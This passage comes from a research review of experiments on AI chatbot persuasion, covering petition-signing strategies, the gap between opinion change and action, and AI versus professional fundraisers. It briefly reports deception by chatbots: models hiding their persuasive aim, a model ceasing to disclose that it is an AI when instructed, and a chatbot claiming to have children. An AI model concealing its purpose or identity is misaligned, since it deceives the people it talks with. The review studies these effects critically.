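In the **combined strategy**, the model received descriptions of the other seven and could use any, all or none of them. For instance, it could begin with a fact, then switch to impact information if the woman already agreed but doubted whether petitions work. A similar combined prompt in the Levers study ranked second at changing attitudes, behind plain information.

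### How much the choice of strategy mattered

All eight strategies raised signing substantially. Issue information had the smallest effect and the combined strategy the largest. The table gives these two results, the overall average, and the average these imply for the other six strategies. The signing rates are approximate because each is the sum of an effect and the control rate of about 21%.

| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) | Approximate signing rate |
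|---|---|---|
| Combined strategy | +23.7 | 45% |
| Emotional activation, implementation intentions, identity labelling, commitment escalation, anticipated regret and impact information (average) | about +19.6 | 41% |
| Issue information | +16.2 | 37% |
| All eight (average) | +19.7 | 41% |

The groups were about the same size, so the average for the six follows from the other figures. Eight effects that average 19.7 points add up to 157.6. Subtracting 16.2 and 23.7 leaves 117.7 for the six, an average of about 19.6.

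With about 1,000 people per strategy and signing rates near 40%, the margin of error on the difference between any two strategies is about 4.3 percentage points, or perhaps 4 after adjusting for people's earlier ratings. The eight effects span 7.5 points, so the average gap between neighbouring strategies in the ranking is about 1.1 points. To detect a gap that small reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 33,000 people per strategy. The order in the middle of the ranking is therefore very weak evidence about which strategies work better, and it would probably change if the experiment were repeated.

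The gap between the best and worst strategies is more informative, but it needs a stricter test than a gap between two strategies chosen in advance, because picking the highest and lowest of eight results tends to produce a larger gap by chance. If all eight strategies worked equally well, the best and worst would typically be about 4.4 points apart, and more than 6.6 points apart only one time in twenty. The actual gap was 7.5 points, so it is unlikely that all eight are equally good, and the combined strategy is probably better than issue information at getting people to sign.

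The combined strategy may have done best because the model chose the right approach for each person, or because using several approaches in one conversation gave people more than one reason to act. Comparing the conversations afterwards would not show which explanation is right, because the model chose the approaches itself. For example, it might have used commitment escalation mainly with people who were already enthusiastic, which would make that approach look more effective than it was. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by letting the model choose its strategies freely with some people and having it use a mix it had chosen for somebody else with others. If choosing for the individual matters, people in the second group should be less likely to sign.

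The researchers write in the abstract that all eight strategies outperformed the most effective strategy for changing attitudes. That strategy, issue information, is one of the eight, so the accurate claim is that the other seven had larger effects on signing. But the six strategies in the middle averaged only 3.4 points more than issue information, so at least one of them exceeded it by less than the margin of error.

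Issue information came last among the strategies, but it still raised the signing rate from about 21% to about 37%, or about 16 extra signatures for every 100 conversations. A charity that already had an accurate, fact-based chatbot would gain another seven or eight by switching to the combined strategy, but most of the benefit comes from having a persuasive conversation of any kind.

### What the strategies had in common

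The eight strategies led to similar signing rates but differed far more in how much they changed support for the petition, with effects from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Participants' ratings also suggest that the models followed their different instructions. The similar signing rates are therefore surprising, and the most likely explanation is something that all the conversations had in common.

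In every persuasive conversation, the model had instructions to get the participant to sign a particular petition. Participants in the control group rated the same petition and had the same chance to sign it, but no model had spent several minutes encouraging them to. Some of the 19.7-point difference may therefore come simply from a direct request. Someone who agrees with Save the Children but has never signed a petition may need only a request, which any of the eight strategies would provide.

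The strategies also overlap. A model can hardly ask the woman to imagine her regret without telling her something about the two-child limit, and a model that gives her facts will usually finish by inviting her to sign. If each conversation mixes several strategies, the strategies' effects will differ less than if each had been used alone.

Another possibility is that many of the people who signed were so close to signing already that almost any encouragement was enough. Others may have been so reluctant that no strategy could have persuaded them in seven minutes. The choice of strategy would then affect only the few people in between.

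The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no group in which the model asked people to sign without following a strategy. The Levers study made this kind of comparison for attitudes, using a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. For petitions, one group could receive a single polite message that explains the petition and asks them to sign, and another could have a full conversation with a model given only the shared instructions. If the single message raised signing by 15 points, most of the effect would come from being asked, whereas a rise of 3 points would suggest that the conversation itself matters much more.

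Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in using AI to prompt action may be getting people to talk with it, and the figures support this. If 100 people talk with a model that uses issue information, about 16 extra people sign. Switching to the combined strategy raises this to about 24, while keeping the weaker strategy and getting another 100 people to talk raises it to about 32.

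### Paid attention, hidden aims and easy acts

The experiments are least informative about how many people would have these conversations by choice. Participants were paid about £1.40 per conversation, and it took about five conversations to gain one extra signature, so each extra signature cost about £7 in participants' pay alone. A campaign that did not pay people to talk would have to attract them in some other way. AISI notes that it is unclear how much people would voluntarily engage in long, information-dense conversations outside a survey.

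One field experiment suggests how much it could matter whether somebody arranges the conversation, though it measured opinions and not signatures. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. People rarely discuss a policy at length with a chatbot unless somebody arranges it, and a petition is no more likely to come up by itself.

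A chatbot on a charity's own petition page would have a more willing audience, since many visitors come there to sign. If 80% would sign without any help, even a perfect persuader could add only 20 percentage points, and a long conversation might make some visitors give up before they reached the form. The chatbot might be more useful in an email to past donors who had not yet signed.

The models also hid their purpose, which an honest campaign might not want to do and a regulator might not allow. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it intends to persuade them. Automated checks rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so disclosure weakened persuasion that rested mostly on true information. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a warning made little difference when a model argued against conspiracy theories.

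Both of those results concern opinions, and disclosure might reduce signing less, because a supporter who learns that a chatbot wants her signature has no particular reason to object. People who collect signatures in the street are open about what they want, and passers-by who agree still sign. Disclosure could matter more with strategies such as commitment escalation, which depend on the person not noticing where the questions lead.

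Relying on models to be honest voluntarily would be a poor safeguard. Faisal describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time, but under 5% of the time after one added instruction never to admit it. The instruction in the petition experiments was about the model's aim, not its identity, but an operator can add either in a sentence.

Finally, signing took only a minute or so, and none of the participants' friends or colleagues would know. When Paler, Marshall and Atallah (2018) offered people in Lebanon a petition against the country's sectarian political system, participants were considerably less willing to sign if they had to do so publicly. A model that can overcome mild reluctance to fill in a form may not persuade someone who fears what her neighbours will think.

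There is some evidence that AI can persuade people to do things that cost money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, although participants donated from a bonus they had just received. A signature is a poor guide to whether someone will make a sustained effort, such as changing their diet or volunteering every week. Charities often treat a petition as the start of a relationship and later ask the people who signed to donate or write to their MP. The researchers kept no names or email addresses, so they could not find out whether people who signed after talking with a model were as likely to respond to those requests as people who signed unprompted.

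## Why effects on opinion and on action do not line up

In the petition experiments, the conversations that raised support for a petition the most did not reliably produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that changing someone's mind and getting them to act "appear to be distinct processes". The experiments give good evidence of some difference, but they compared too few kinds of conversation to show that effects on opinion and action are unrelated.

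### Comparing whole groups

The researchers treated each version of the persuasive conversation, or condition, as a single data point. In the first experiment, five models each held three kinds of conversation, which made 15 conditions with about 430 people in each. The second experiment had eight conditions, one for each strategy, with about 1,000 people in each. For every condition, the researchers calculated the effect on support for the petition and on signing it. If conversations get people to sign mainly by improving their opinion of the petition, conditions with a larger effect on support should also have a larger effect on signing.

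Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they had learned new information from the conversation. The table shows how closely the averages for each condition correlated.

| Correlation across conditions | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Self-reported learning and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
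| Self-reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Conversations that taught people more, by their own account, changed opinions more. They did not get more people to sign.

The effects of the prompts fit this pattern. In the first experiment, issue information raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly drawn prompts, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, issue information had the largest effect on opinion and the smallest on signing, about 4 points below the average of the other seven strategies (with a margin of error of about 3 points). Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, this evidence does not depend on how well people can judge what they have learned.

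Information about the issue raised signing considerably, but models that relied on facts were no better at getting signatures than models that used other approaches, and were probably slightly worse. Hackenburg and colleagues write that information drives persuasion on attitudes but not on behaviour, which goes further than these results show.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

Researchers who study elections distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a well-known 2008 experiment on mobilisation by Gerber, Green and Larimer, who sent American voters mail reminding them that whether they vote is public record. The mailing gave people a reason to turn out without favouring any candidate.

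The petition experiments may have involved both processes, in different people. The effects on opinion came mainly from participants who did not yet support their petition, while the effects on signing came mainly from those who already did. In the first experiment, the researchers counted participants as supporters if they had rated the petition above 5 out of 7 before the conversation. For example, the woman with the child poverty petition might rate it 6 both before and after talking with the model, and sign it, while her neighbour might go from 3 to 5 and not sign.

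In an invented example, 60 out of 100 people agree with a petition, 30% of those who agree sign it, and nobody else does:

signatures = people who agree × share of them who sign = 60 × 0.30 = 18

If 60 of 100 people support a petition and 30% of supporters sign it, it gets 18 signatures. A model that persuades ten more people, without making supporters any more likely to sign, raises the total to 70 × 0.30 = 21, a gain of 3. A second model that persuades nobody but doubles the share of supporters who sign raises it to 60 × 0.60 = 36, a gain of 18. A survey of opinions would show an effect only for the first model, although the second gained six times as many signatures. Even if the first model persuaded all 40 people who had not agreed, it would gain only 12.

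The advantage of mobilising existing supporters over winning converts depends on how many people already agree and how many of them already act. If 20 people agree with a petition and 80% of them would sign it without persuasion, it gets 16 signatures. Ten converts who sign at the same rate would add 8, while getting every existing supporter to sign would add only 4. In the experiments, only about a fifth of people signed without persuasion, so there were probably many supporters left to mobilise. Changing opinions might matter more for a less popular cause, or among people who have already done what they are willing to do.

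The example also assumes that new supporters are as likely to sign as long-standing ones. Someone who has just moved from mild opposition to mild agreement will probably be less willing to give a charity her email address, which would make the gain from persuasion even smaller.

Whether facts lead to action may also depend on which kind of attitude they change. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, distinguish instrumental attitudes, such as whether an act is useful, from experiential ones, such as whether it is pleasant. Across studies, experiential attitudes correlate with behaviour at about 0.30 and instrumental ones at 0.19. Facts about child poverty bear mainly on whether scrapping the two-child limit would be useful, and may do little to change how the woman feels about signing. However, much of this research is on health behaviours like exercise,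 where feelings about the act probably matter more than they do for a form that takes a minute to complete.

The analyses by prior support were exploratory and not preregistered. The explanation fits the data well, but it still needs a study designed to test it. Researchers could recruit only people who already agree with a petition but have not signed it, then check whether issue information loses its advantage in changing opinions while the other strategies keep theirs in getting signatures.

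### What the result does not say about individuals

The correlations in the table compare averages for groups of several hundred people or more. They do not show whether a person who favours a petition is more likely to sign it than someone who opposes it, so people's attitudes may still predict their acts.

In the invented example, every signer is a supporter. The correlation between agreeing and signing among the 100 people is about 0.38 before either model intervenes, and it stays positive afterwards. But the model that changes opinions more still gains fewer signatures.

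Other research finds that attitudes do predict behaviour, though imperfectly. Conner and Norman combined meta-analyses covering 426 studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later, and found an average correlation of 0.30. In 239 studies that also took past behaviour into account, attitudes still weakly predicted behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.14. Changing attitudes also tends to change behaviour. Conner and Norman report a 2016 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of 87 interventions that succeeded in improving people's attitudes, by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. The same interventions changed behaviour by an average of 0.38 standard deviations.

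The petition experiments provide strong evidence that average effects on opinion and action can differ. All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, but some produced no clear change of opinion, and the one with the weakest effect on opinion raised support by only 0.02 standard deviations. A model can therefore get many people to act without noticeably raising average support.

They also tested whether strategies rank in the same order by their effect on opinion as by their effect on signatures, though the evidence is weakest on this point. This is the question that matters most for earlier research on AI persuasion, nearly all of which measured only attitudes. If the rankings were unrelated, a finding such as the advantage of information in the Levers study would not help predict which prompt gets people to act.

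### How much 15 or eight data points can show

A correlation based on a few data points is very uncertain, even if thousands of people contributed to each one. The usual way to calculate its 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to another scale, add and subtract the margin of error there, and convert the results back:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of conditions and ln is the natural logarithm. For the first experiment, r = 0.05 gives z = 0.05, and with 15 conditions the margin is 0.57. Converting back to r gives an interval from −0.47 to 0.55. For the second experiment, r = 0.18 with eight conditions gives an interval from −0.60 to 0.79. Combining the two experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51.

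These results rule out a near-perfect link in the first experiment, but a correlation of 0.5 lies inside all three intervals. The results also allow a moderate negative link, in which the conversations that changed opinions most produced somewhat fewer signatures. The intervals for the first experiment are probably too narrow, because its 15 conditions are not independent. If Grok 4 is unusually persuasive, for instance, that affects three of them.

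Noise in the effects themselves adds to the uncertainty. Each effect is an estimate from a limited number of people, and random errors blur whatever pattern the true effects have. The observed correlation therefore tends to be smaller than the true one:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. It is 1 if the measure has no noise and 0 if it is all noise. Researchers use reliability to correct observed correlations for noise, but the correction is easy to get wrong. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, used it to estimate how closely laboratory results match results from real settings, and published a corrected correlation of 0.80. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)* credits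 David Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, with noticing that Coppock and Green had squared the reliabilities, which makes the adjustment too large. The correct calculation, which also fixes two smaller mistakes, is 0.65 / √(0.88 × 0.90), or 0.73.

In the second petition experiment, we can estimate the reliability of the signing effects from a test of whether the eight strategies differed. The test statistic was 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7. Noise therefore accounts for roughly 7 / 22.4, or 31%, of the variation between strategies, so the reliability is about 0.69. The effects on support differed much more from one another, so 0.9 is a reasonable guess for their reliability. A true correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of effects would then appear as 0.5 × √(0.69 × 0.9), or about 0.39.

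The first experiment was noisier because each condition had fewer than half as many people. The standard error of each signing effect was around 2.3 points. If the true effects typically differed from their average by 2 points, the reliability of the estimates would be 2² / (2² + 2.3²), or 0.43. If the reliability for effects on support was 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.35, and an experiment with 15 conditions would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

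The figure of 2 points matters a great deal because it reflects how similar the strategies were at getting signatures. If all the conversations had raised signing by the same amount, the differences between the estimates would be only noise and no correlation could appear, however closely opinion and action are linked in general. Similarly, height helps basketball players, but a team whose players were all within a centimetre in height would show no link between height and points scored. A much better test would compare conversations that differ widely in how many people they get to sign, including some that barely work.

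The eight strategies were so similar that even a real link between their effects on opinion and on signing would make little practical difference among them. On a straight-line fit with a correlation of 0.18, switching from the strategy that changed opinions least to the one that changed them most would add about 1.4 signatures per 100 conversations (0.18 × 7.5, the range of the signing effects in points). If the true correlation were at the top of its interval, the gain would be about 6.

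Noise can exaggerate a link between effects on opinion and action as well as hide it. The same people supplied both measures, so a group that happened to contain many easily persuaded people would have inflated effects on both support and signing. This would raise the observed correlation, though by how much is unclear.

The result from the second experiment also depends heavily on issue information, which had the largest effect on opinion and the smallest on signing. This lowers the overall correlation, so the correlation among the other seven strategies must be above 0.18. The ranges of the effects suggest it was probably about 0.6 or 0.7, though with only seven data points that figure is also very uncertain. Excluding issue information because it breaks the pattern would be bad practice, especially as it had the most research behind it, but the other strategies suggest a narrower conclusion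 than the one in the paper's abstract. Among strategies designed to get people to act, those that improve opinions more may also produce more signatures, and issue information may be an exception because it is unusually good at changing opinions.

Researchers would need about 50 strategies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, if the effects were as reliable as those in the second experiment. At 1,000 people per strategy, that means 50,000 participants. The 200 random prompts in the first experiment cannot serve as the extra strategies, because too few people got each one.

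### Learning as a cause or a report

In the first experiment, learning was clearly more closely correlated with opinion than with signing. The interval for its correlation with opinion runs from 0.65 to 0.96, and the interval for its correlation with signing runs from −0.61 to 0.39, so the two do not overlap. In the second experiment, the intervals do overlap, but a test that allows for both correlations coming from the same eight strategies gives a probability of about 1% that such a large difference would arise by chance.

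The ratings of learning are harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as a sign that a conversation conveyed information, which then changed opinions. People may instead say they learned a lot because the conversation convinced them. A participant persuaded that the two-child limit is indefensible may assume she learned something, even if the model mostly repeated what she already knew. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, people felt they had learned just as much when more of the claims they heard were false, so the feeling of learning is at best a rough indicator of knowledge.

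The format of the questions may also contribute. Learning and support are both ratings that people give on a screen within minutes of each other, while signing is an act that takes a little effort. A conversation that leaves a good general impression could raise both ratings without affecting signatures. Averaging over hundreds of people evens out individual tendencies to give high or low scores, but it does not remove an impression that a particular kind of conversation leaves on most people.

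Both petition experiments, which assigned prompts at random, provide better evidence than these correlations that information changes opinions. So do the election studies in which researchers barred chatbots from using facts. The ratings of learning are consistent with those results but add little to them.

The near-zero correlation between signing and people's ratings of how much they learned is also hard to interpret, because the averages combine prior supporters with everyone else. If signatures come mainly from prior supporters, only their learning matters for signing, and they may have known most of the facts already. Comparing supporters' ratings with the effect on supporters' signing would test more directly whether information mobilises people, and a short quiz on the issue would measure learning better than self-ratings.

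### The replication and the ceiling check

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that the pattern appeared in both experiments. In the first, the comparisons of opinion with signing, the analysis of information and the correlations with learning were all exploratory, so that experiment alone would be weak evidence. The researchers then preregistered the same analyses for the second experiment and got similar results for all three.

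This is good evidence that they did not find the difference by searching for it. The evidence is especially strong for the information strategy, which was specifically predicted to do relatively well on opinion but no better than other strategies on signing. Replication helps less with the correlation between opinion and signing, because two experiments that each have little chance of detecting a moderate link can easily both miss it.

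Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether ceilings on the rating scale account for the pattern and found that they do not. Ceilings were a possible explanation because supporters have little room to rise on the scale but can still go from not signing to signing. That alone could make it look as if one group was persuaded and the other mobilised.

This kind of check can show that the result doesn't depend on people at the top of the scale, but it can't reveal changes that the question didn't measure. Conner and Norman describe several features of an attitude's strength that affect how well it predicts behaviour, such as how important the attitude is to a person and how certain she is of it. In one study they review, on precautions against Covid-19, researchers tested eight such features together. Attitudes predicted behaviour better among people who considered those attitudes important and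 among people whose thoughts and feelings about the precautions agreed.

Someone who rates the petition 6 out of 7 both before and after the conversation may therefore have come to care a great deal about child poverty, when before it was only one of many causes she approved of. An emotional appeal or a reminder of her values might have this effect more often than a list of statistics. If so, opinion and action would be more closely related than they appear from the ratings, and the experiments would have missed the link because they asked only how favourable people were. It would be easy to test this by also asking how important the issue is to them.

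### What research on human messages found

Anyone who tests messages before a campaign faces the same problem, because asking people what they think of a message is much cheaper than waiting to see what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite four works to support the claim that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, but three of the four mostly found good agreement between the cheaper measure and the more realistic one.

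*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) addresses the question most directly. It reviews 317 studies of 22 ways in which messages can vary, and compares effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within the same study. The relative persuasiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" on all three. Intentions were the best guide to behaviour, so O'Keefe recommends measuring intentions when testing messages in advance.

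Three explanations could reconcile this with the petition experiments. Averaging over many studies reduces noise, so a real correspondence is easier to see than it is with eight strategies. The petition experiments also measured support for the petition and its sponsor rather than intention, and that support is further from the act of signing than an answer to "How likely are you to sign this today?" Finally, conversations with language models may differ from human messages. A model can supply dozens of facts, which may change opinions more than all but a few human messages do, without giving supporters any new reason to act.

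Conner and Norman report further evidence of agreement from two reviews, in which experiments with larger effects on intentions tended to have larger effects on behaviour. The correlation was 0.57 in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, which also showed that strengthening intentions changes behaviour by a smaller amount, and 0.50 in Rhodes and Dickau's later review of 11 experiments on physical activity. Like the petition experiments, these reviews compare interventions, but they concern intentions instead of attitudes. The interval from each petition experiment includes 0.50, so the petition results do not contradict the older ones.

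Coppock and Green compared laboratory and field experiments on the same question. They started from about 80 articles and kept 12 matched pairs of studies, which gave 21 pairs of effects. Larger laboratory effects tended to go with larger field effects, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is high given that some pairs measured quite different things, such as hypothetical donations in the laboratory and real donations in the field. But many of the studies were small, with a median of about 40 people per group, and researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when the results are striking.

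Their invented example shows how much selective publication could distort a correlation. Across eight pairs of laboratory and field effects, the correlation is 0.14, but it rises to 0.76 if the researchers leave two of the pairs unreported. The correlation of 0.18 across the eight petition strategies could likewise change a lot if one or two strategies were added or removed.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares survey answers with real votes. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. The researchers later asked 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same towns to decide on invented applicants with similar descriptions. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were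 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The most accurate version of the survey, which showed two applicants side by side, reproduced this gap almost exactly. Its estimates for all the characteristics were on average within 2 percentage points of the real effects.

The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants would be turned away. It implied that voters would reject about 21%, but they had rejected 37%. Results also depended on the survey's format and who took it. Surveys that showed one applicant at a time greatly understated the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, and a sample of students and university staff showed no such penalty. So with a suitable design and sample, survey answers can be a good guide to which factors influence a real decision, but they may still be a poor guide to how often people act.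 The respondents were also making the same decision as the voters, whereas rating a petition is a different task from signing it.

The fourth work is less encouraging. Like the petition experiments, it tested information. In the autumn of 2022, UCLA Health, a Californian health system, texted its patients to encourage them to get a new Covid-19 booster. Some messages said only that the booster was available, and others added facts about it, such as who was eligible or how it differed from earlier vaccines. In an online experiment with 1,774 people, the added facts raised intentions to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. But among 111,126 patients who received one of these messages, the added facts produced no detectable increase in vaccination.

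Over four weeks, 12.4% of patients who received no message got the booster, and reminders raised this by 1.1 percentage points on average. As with the petitions, prompting people to act had an effect, but giving them more information did not increase the effect.

In this comparison, the people who stated their intentions online were not the patients who received the messages. Participants in a paid study probably read a text more carefully than patients who get it on a working day, so the added facts may have failed because patients skimmed them, rather than because better-informed people are no more likely to get vaccinated. The petition experiments avoid this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and signatures in the same people after the same conversation, so differences in attention cannot explain why issue information did well at changing opinions but poorly at getting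 signatures.

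## Asking for money

Donations can show effects of persuasion that petition signatures can't, because donors decide how much to give as well as whether to give. For example, a supporter who would have given 20p anyway might give 50p after a conversation. In the most direct comparison so far, a language model increased donations much more than professional fundraisers did, although the sums were small and both the model and the fundraisers communicated by text.

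### Strangers asking strangers

Research on such requests began with conversations between people. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly made one member of each pair the persuader. The persuader had to try to persuade the other person to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The researchers offered persuaders tips and example sentences, while the other participants knew only that they would talk about a charity. After at least ten turns, both people privately entered an amount to donate. Across 1,017 conversations, 54% of the people the persuaders spoke to gave something.

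Wang and colleagues wanted to build a persuasive chatbot, so they needed to know what human persuaders do. Four research assistants labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, using ten strategies. Seven were appeals:

- logical argument;
- emotion;
- the charity's credentials;
- asking for a small sum first;
- the persuader's own promise to donate;
- a personal story;
- practical information about how to donate.

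The other three were questions about the charity, about the task and about the listener's own life.

Only practical information, such as how the researchers would deduct the money from the participant's pay, had a statistically clear association with giving. Facts about what a gift would achieve came under logical argument and credentials, and neither of these was clearly associated with giving.

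The result does not show that practical information persuades people. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone who has already decided to give is more likely to ask how, and the persuader then explains. Emotional appeals could look useless even if they helped, because a persuader who faces a reluctant partner may try one after another. Random assignment prevented persuaders from choosing their partners, but they still chose what to write as the conversation went on. With ten strategies tested, the one clear association could also be due to chance.

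It also matters to record actual donations, because roughly four in ten people who agreed in these chats to donate then entered no donation, and about one in ten entered less than they had promised. Some may have agreed out of politeness, since they didn't have to pay when they said yes.

### Assigning the strategy at random

A year later, some of the same researchers built the chatbot. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 790 people talked with "Jessie", which asked them to give part of a $2 payment to Save the Children. Jessie, which was not a large language model, followed a fixed agenda and took most of its appeals from sentences that human persuaders had written in the earlier study. In one published conversation, it spoke as if it had children, saying it wondered how it would cope with raising them in Syria.

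The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four openings: personal questions (such as whether they had children), questions about the charity and past donations, both kinds, or none. The appeals then came in the same order for everyone. Overall, 45% of people donated. The groups that got no questions gave most often, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With about 200 people per opening, a comparison between two openings has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

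Random assignment at least makes that comparison fair. The study also found that people who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, but the researchers could not assign that belief. They assigned only a label, "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", which made almost no difference to what people believed. Of those who saw "Jessie", 34% thought they were talking with a person, compared with 36% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)". The belief itself may not have led people to donate, since someone in a generous mood may be more likely both to think Jessie is human and to give.

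### A language model against professional fundraisers

In their fourth study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how well an AI and human canvassers could persuade people to give money, rather than change their opinions. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The researchers chose that charity so that the canvassers would have the best chance. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could again win prizes for the best results. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had persuaded people most consistently in the earlier studies. The researchers told it to use impact information.

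Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked with the model, 1,019 talked with a canvasser, and 341 had a neutral conversation with an AI. The persuasive conversations typically lasted five turns and ten minutes. Each participant then decided how much of their £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Each percentage point in the results is therefore one penny per person.

| Comparison | Difference in average gift per person | 95% range |
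|---|---|---|
| Model and control group | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers and control group | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Model and canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

For every 100 people, the model raised about £21 that the charity would not otherwise have received, and the canvassers raised about £7.

The researchers describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio compares increases over the control group, not total donations, which include what people would have given anyway. The ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7p. If that difference stayed the same, the model would be a little over twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect were at the top of its range, and about eleven times as effective if it were at the bottom.

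The model did better both at getting people to give and at getting them to give more. The share who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p higher. An invented example that fits these differences shows how they combine:

average gift per person = share who give × average gift among givers

Suppose 80% of the people who talk with a canvasser give, and those who give average 60p. The canvasser then raises 48p per person (0.80 × 60p). With the model, 86% would give an average of 72.9p, which comes to 62.7p per person. The higher share of givers alone would have added 3.6p per person, and the larger gifts alone 10.3p. With other starting levels that fit the published differences, larger gifts also account for more than half of the model's lead.

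In the same example, the control group would have given 41.4p per person. The model's conversations would then have raised only about 1.3 times as much in total as the canvassers' did, even though the model's increase was more than three times as large.

A yes-or-no measure, such as signing a petition, would have missed most of this lead. The comparison among givers may also understate the lead, because if the model persuaded some reluctant people to give just a few pence, they would have lowered its average donation.

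### What could explain the lead

It is risky to credit impact information for the model's win, because the model was instructed to use it and the study tested no other strategy. Claude might have raised just as much by describing hungry children or simply by asking well. In the second petition experiment, very different strategies produced similar numbers of signatures.

Participants' ratings do not settle whether impact information was the main cause. Participants rated their partner on the same seven mechanisms that the petition strategies targeted, and the model scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The largest gap was for making plans (15.0 points on a 100-point scale), followed by step-by-step commitment (12.6) and impact information (10.3). If impact information had been the main cause, one would expect it to stand out, but it came third. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues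 note that people may have given higher ratings on every mechanism because they felt convinced.

The two sides also differed in much more than strategy, including speed and message length. In the studies of opinions, the model lost its lead over the debaters when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. The donation study had no such condition, so it cannot show how much of the model's lead came from speed and length.

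The study also doesn't show that a chatbot would beat the same canvassers on a doorstep. They could not use their voices or faces, or see whether someone was smiling or edging away. They also usually seek larger donations. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each. Getting that much from the few people who agree takes a different skill from persuading someone who has just received £1 to give another 20p of it. The £1 limit also hides any difference between a person who would have stopped at £1 and one who would have given £20.

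The canvassers were paid £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and brought in an extra 7p. No charity would fundraise on those terms, so the result is a poor guide to costs in practice, where a model's ability to hold many conversations at once would clearly matter. Neither group's effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### A convincing adviser that raised nothing

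Being more convincing does not always bring in more money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those who had an adviser who it was.

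People found the model's advice much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. The model wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave facts about the charity more often. But people who talked with it planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but they are still evidence against a large increase. A rise as big as the one in the fundraising study, 21% of the money available, would have been about £20.

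The most obvious difference is that nobody had told this model to raise money. The researchers described the decision to it and asked it to stay on topic. In 87% of conversations it affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. But when the researchers had the model make the decision without a participant, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it adapted to the other person instead of arguing for the choice it made alone.

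This fits the idea that a persuasive aim matters more than fluency or facts. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including whether the money at stake was a small chance of winning £97 or a pound already earned. The evidence about ratings is firmer. In Maier and colleagues' study, the adviser that people rated as far more convincing had no detectable advantage in changing how much they gave, so high ratings alone cannot explain why Claude raised more than the canvassers.

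### Short appeals by models and people

Most charities reach people through posts and emails rather than conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared short appeals written by GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people, in two experiments with 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant saw six social media posts on one page, for six real cancer research charities, and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Posts could be up to 280 characters long, and participants did not know who had written them.

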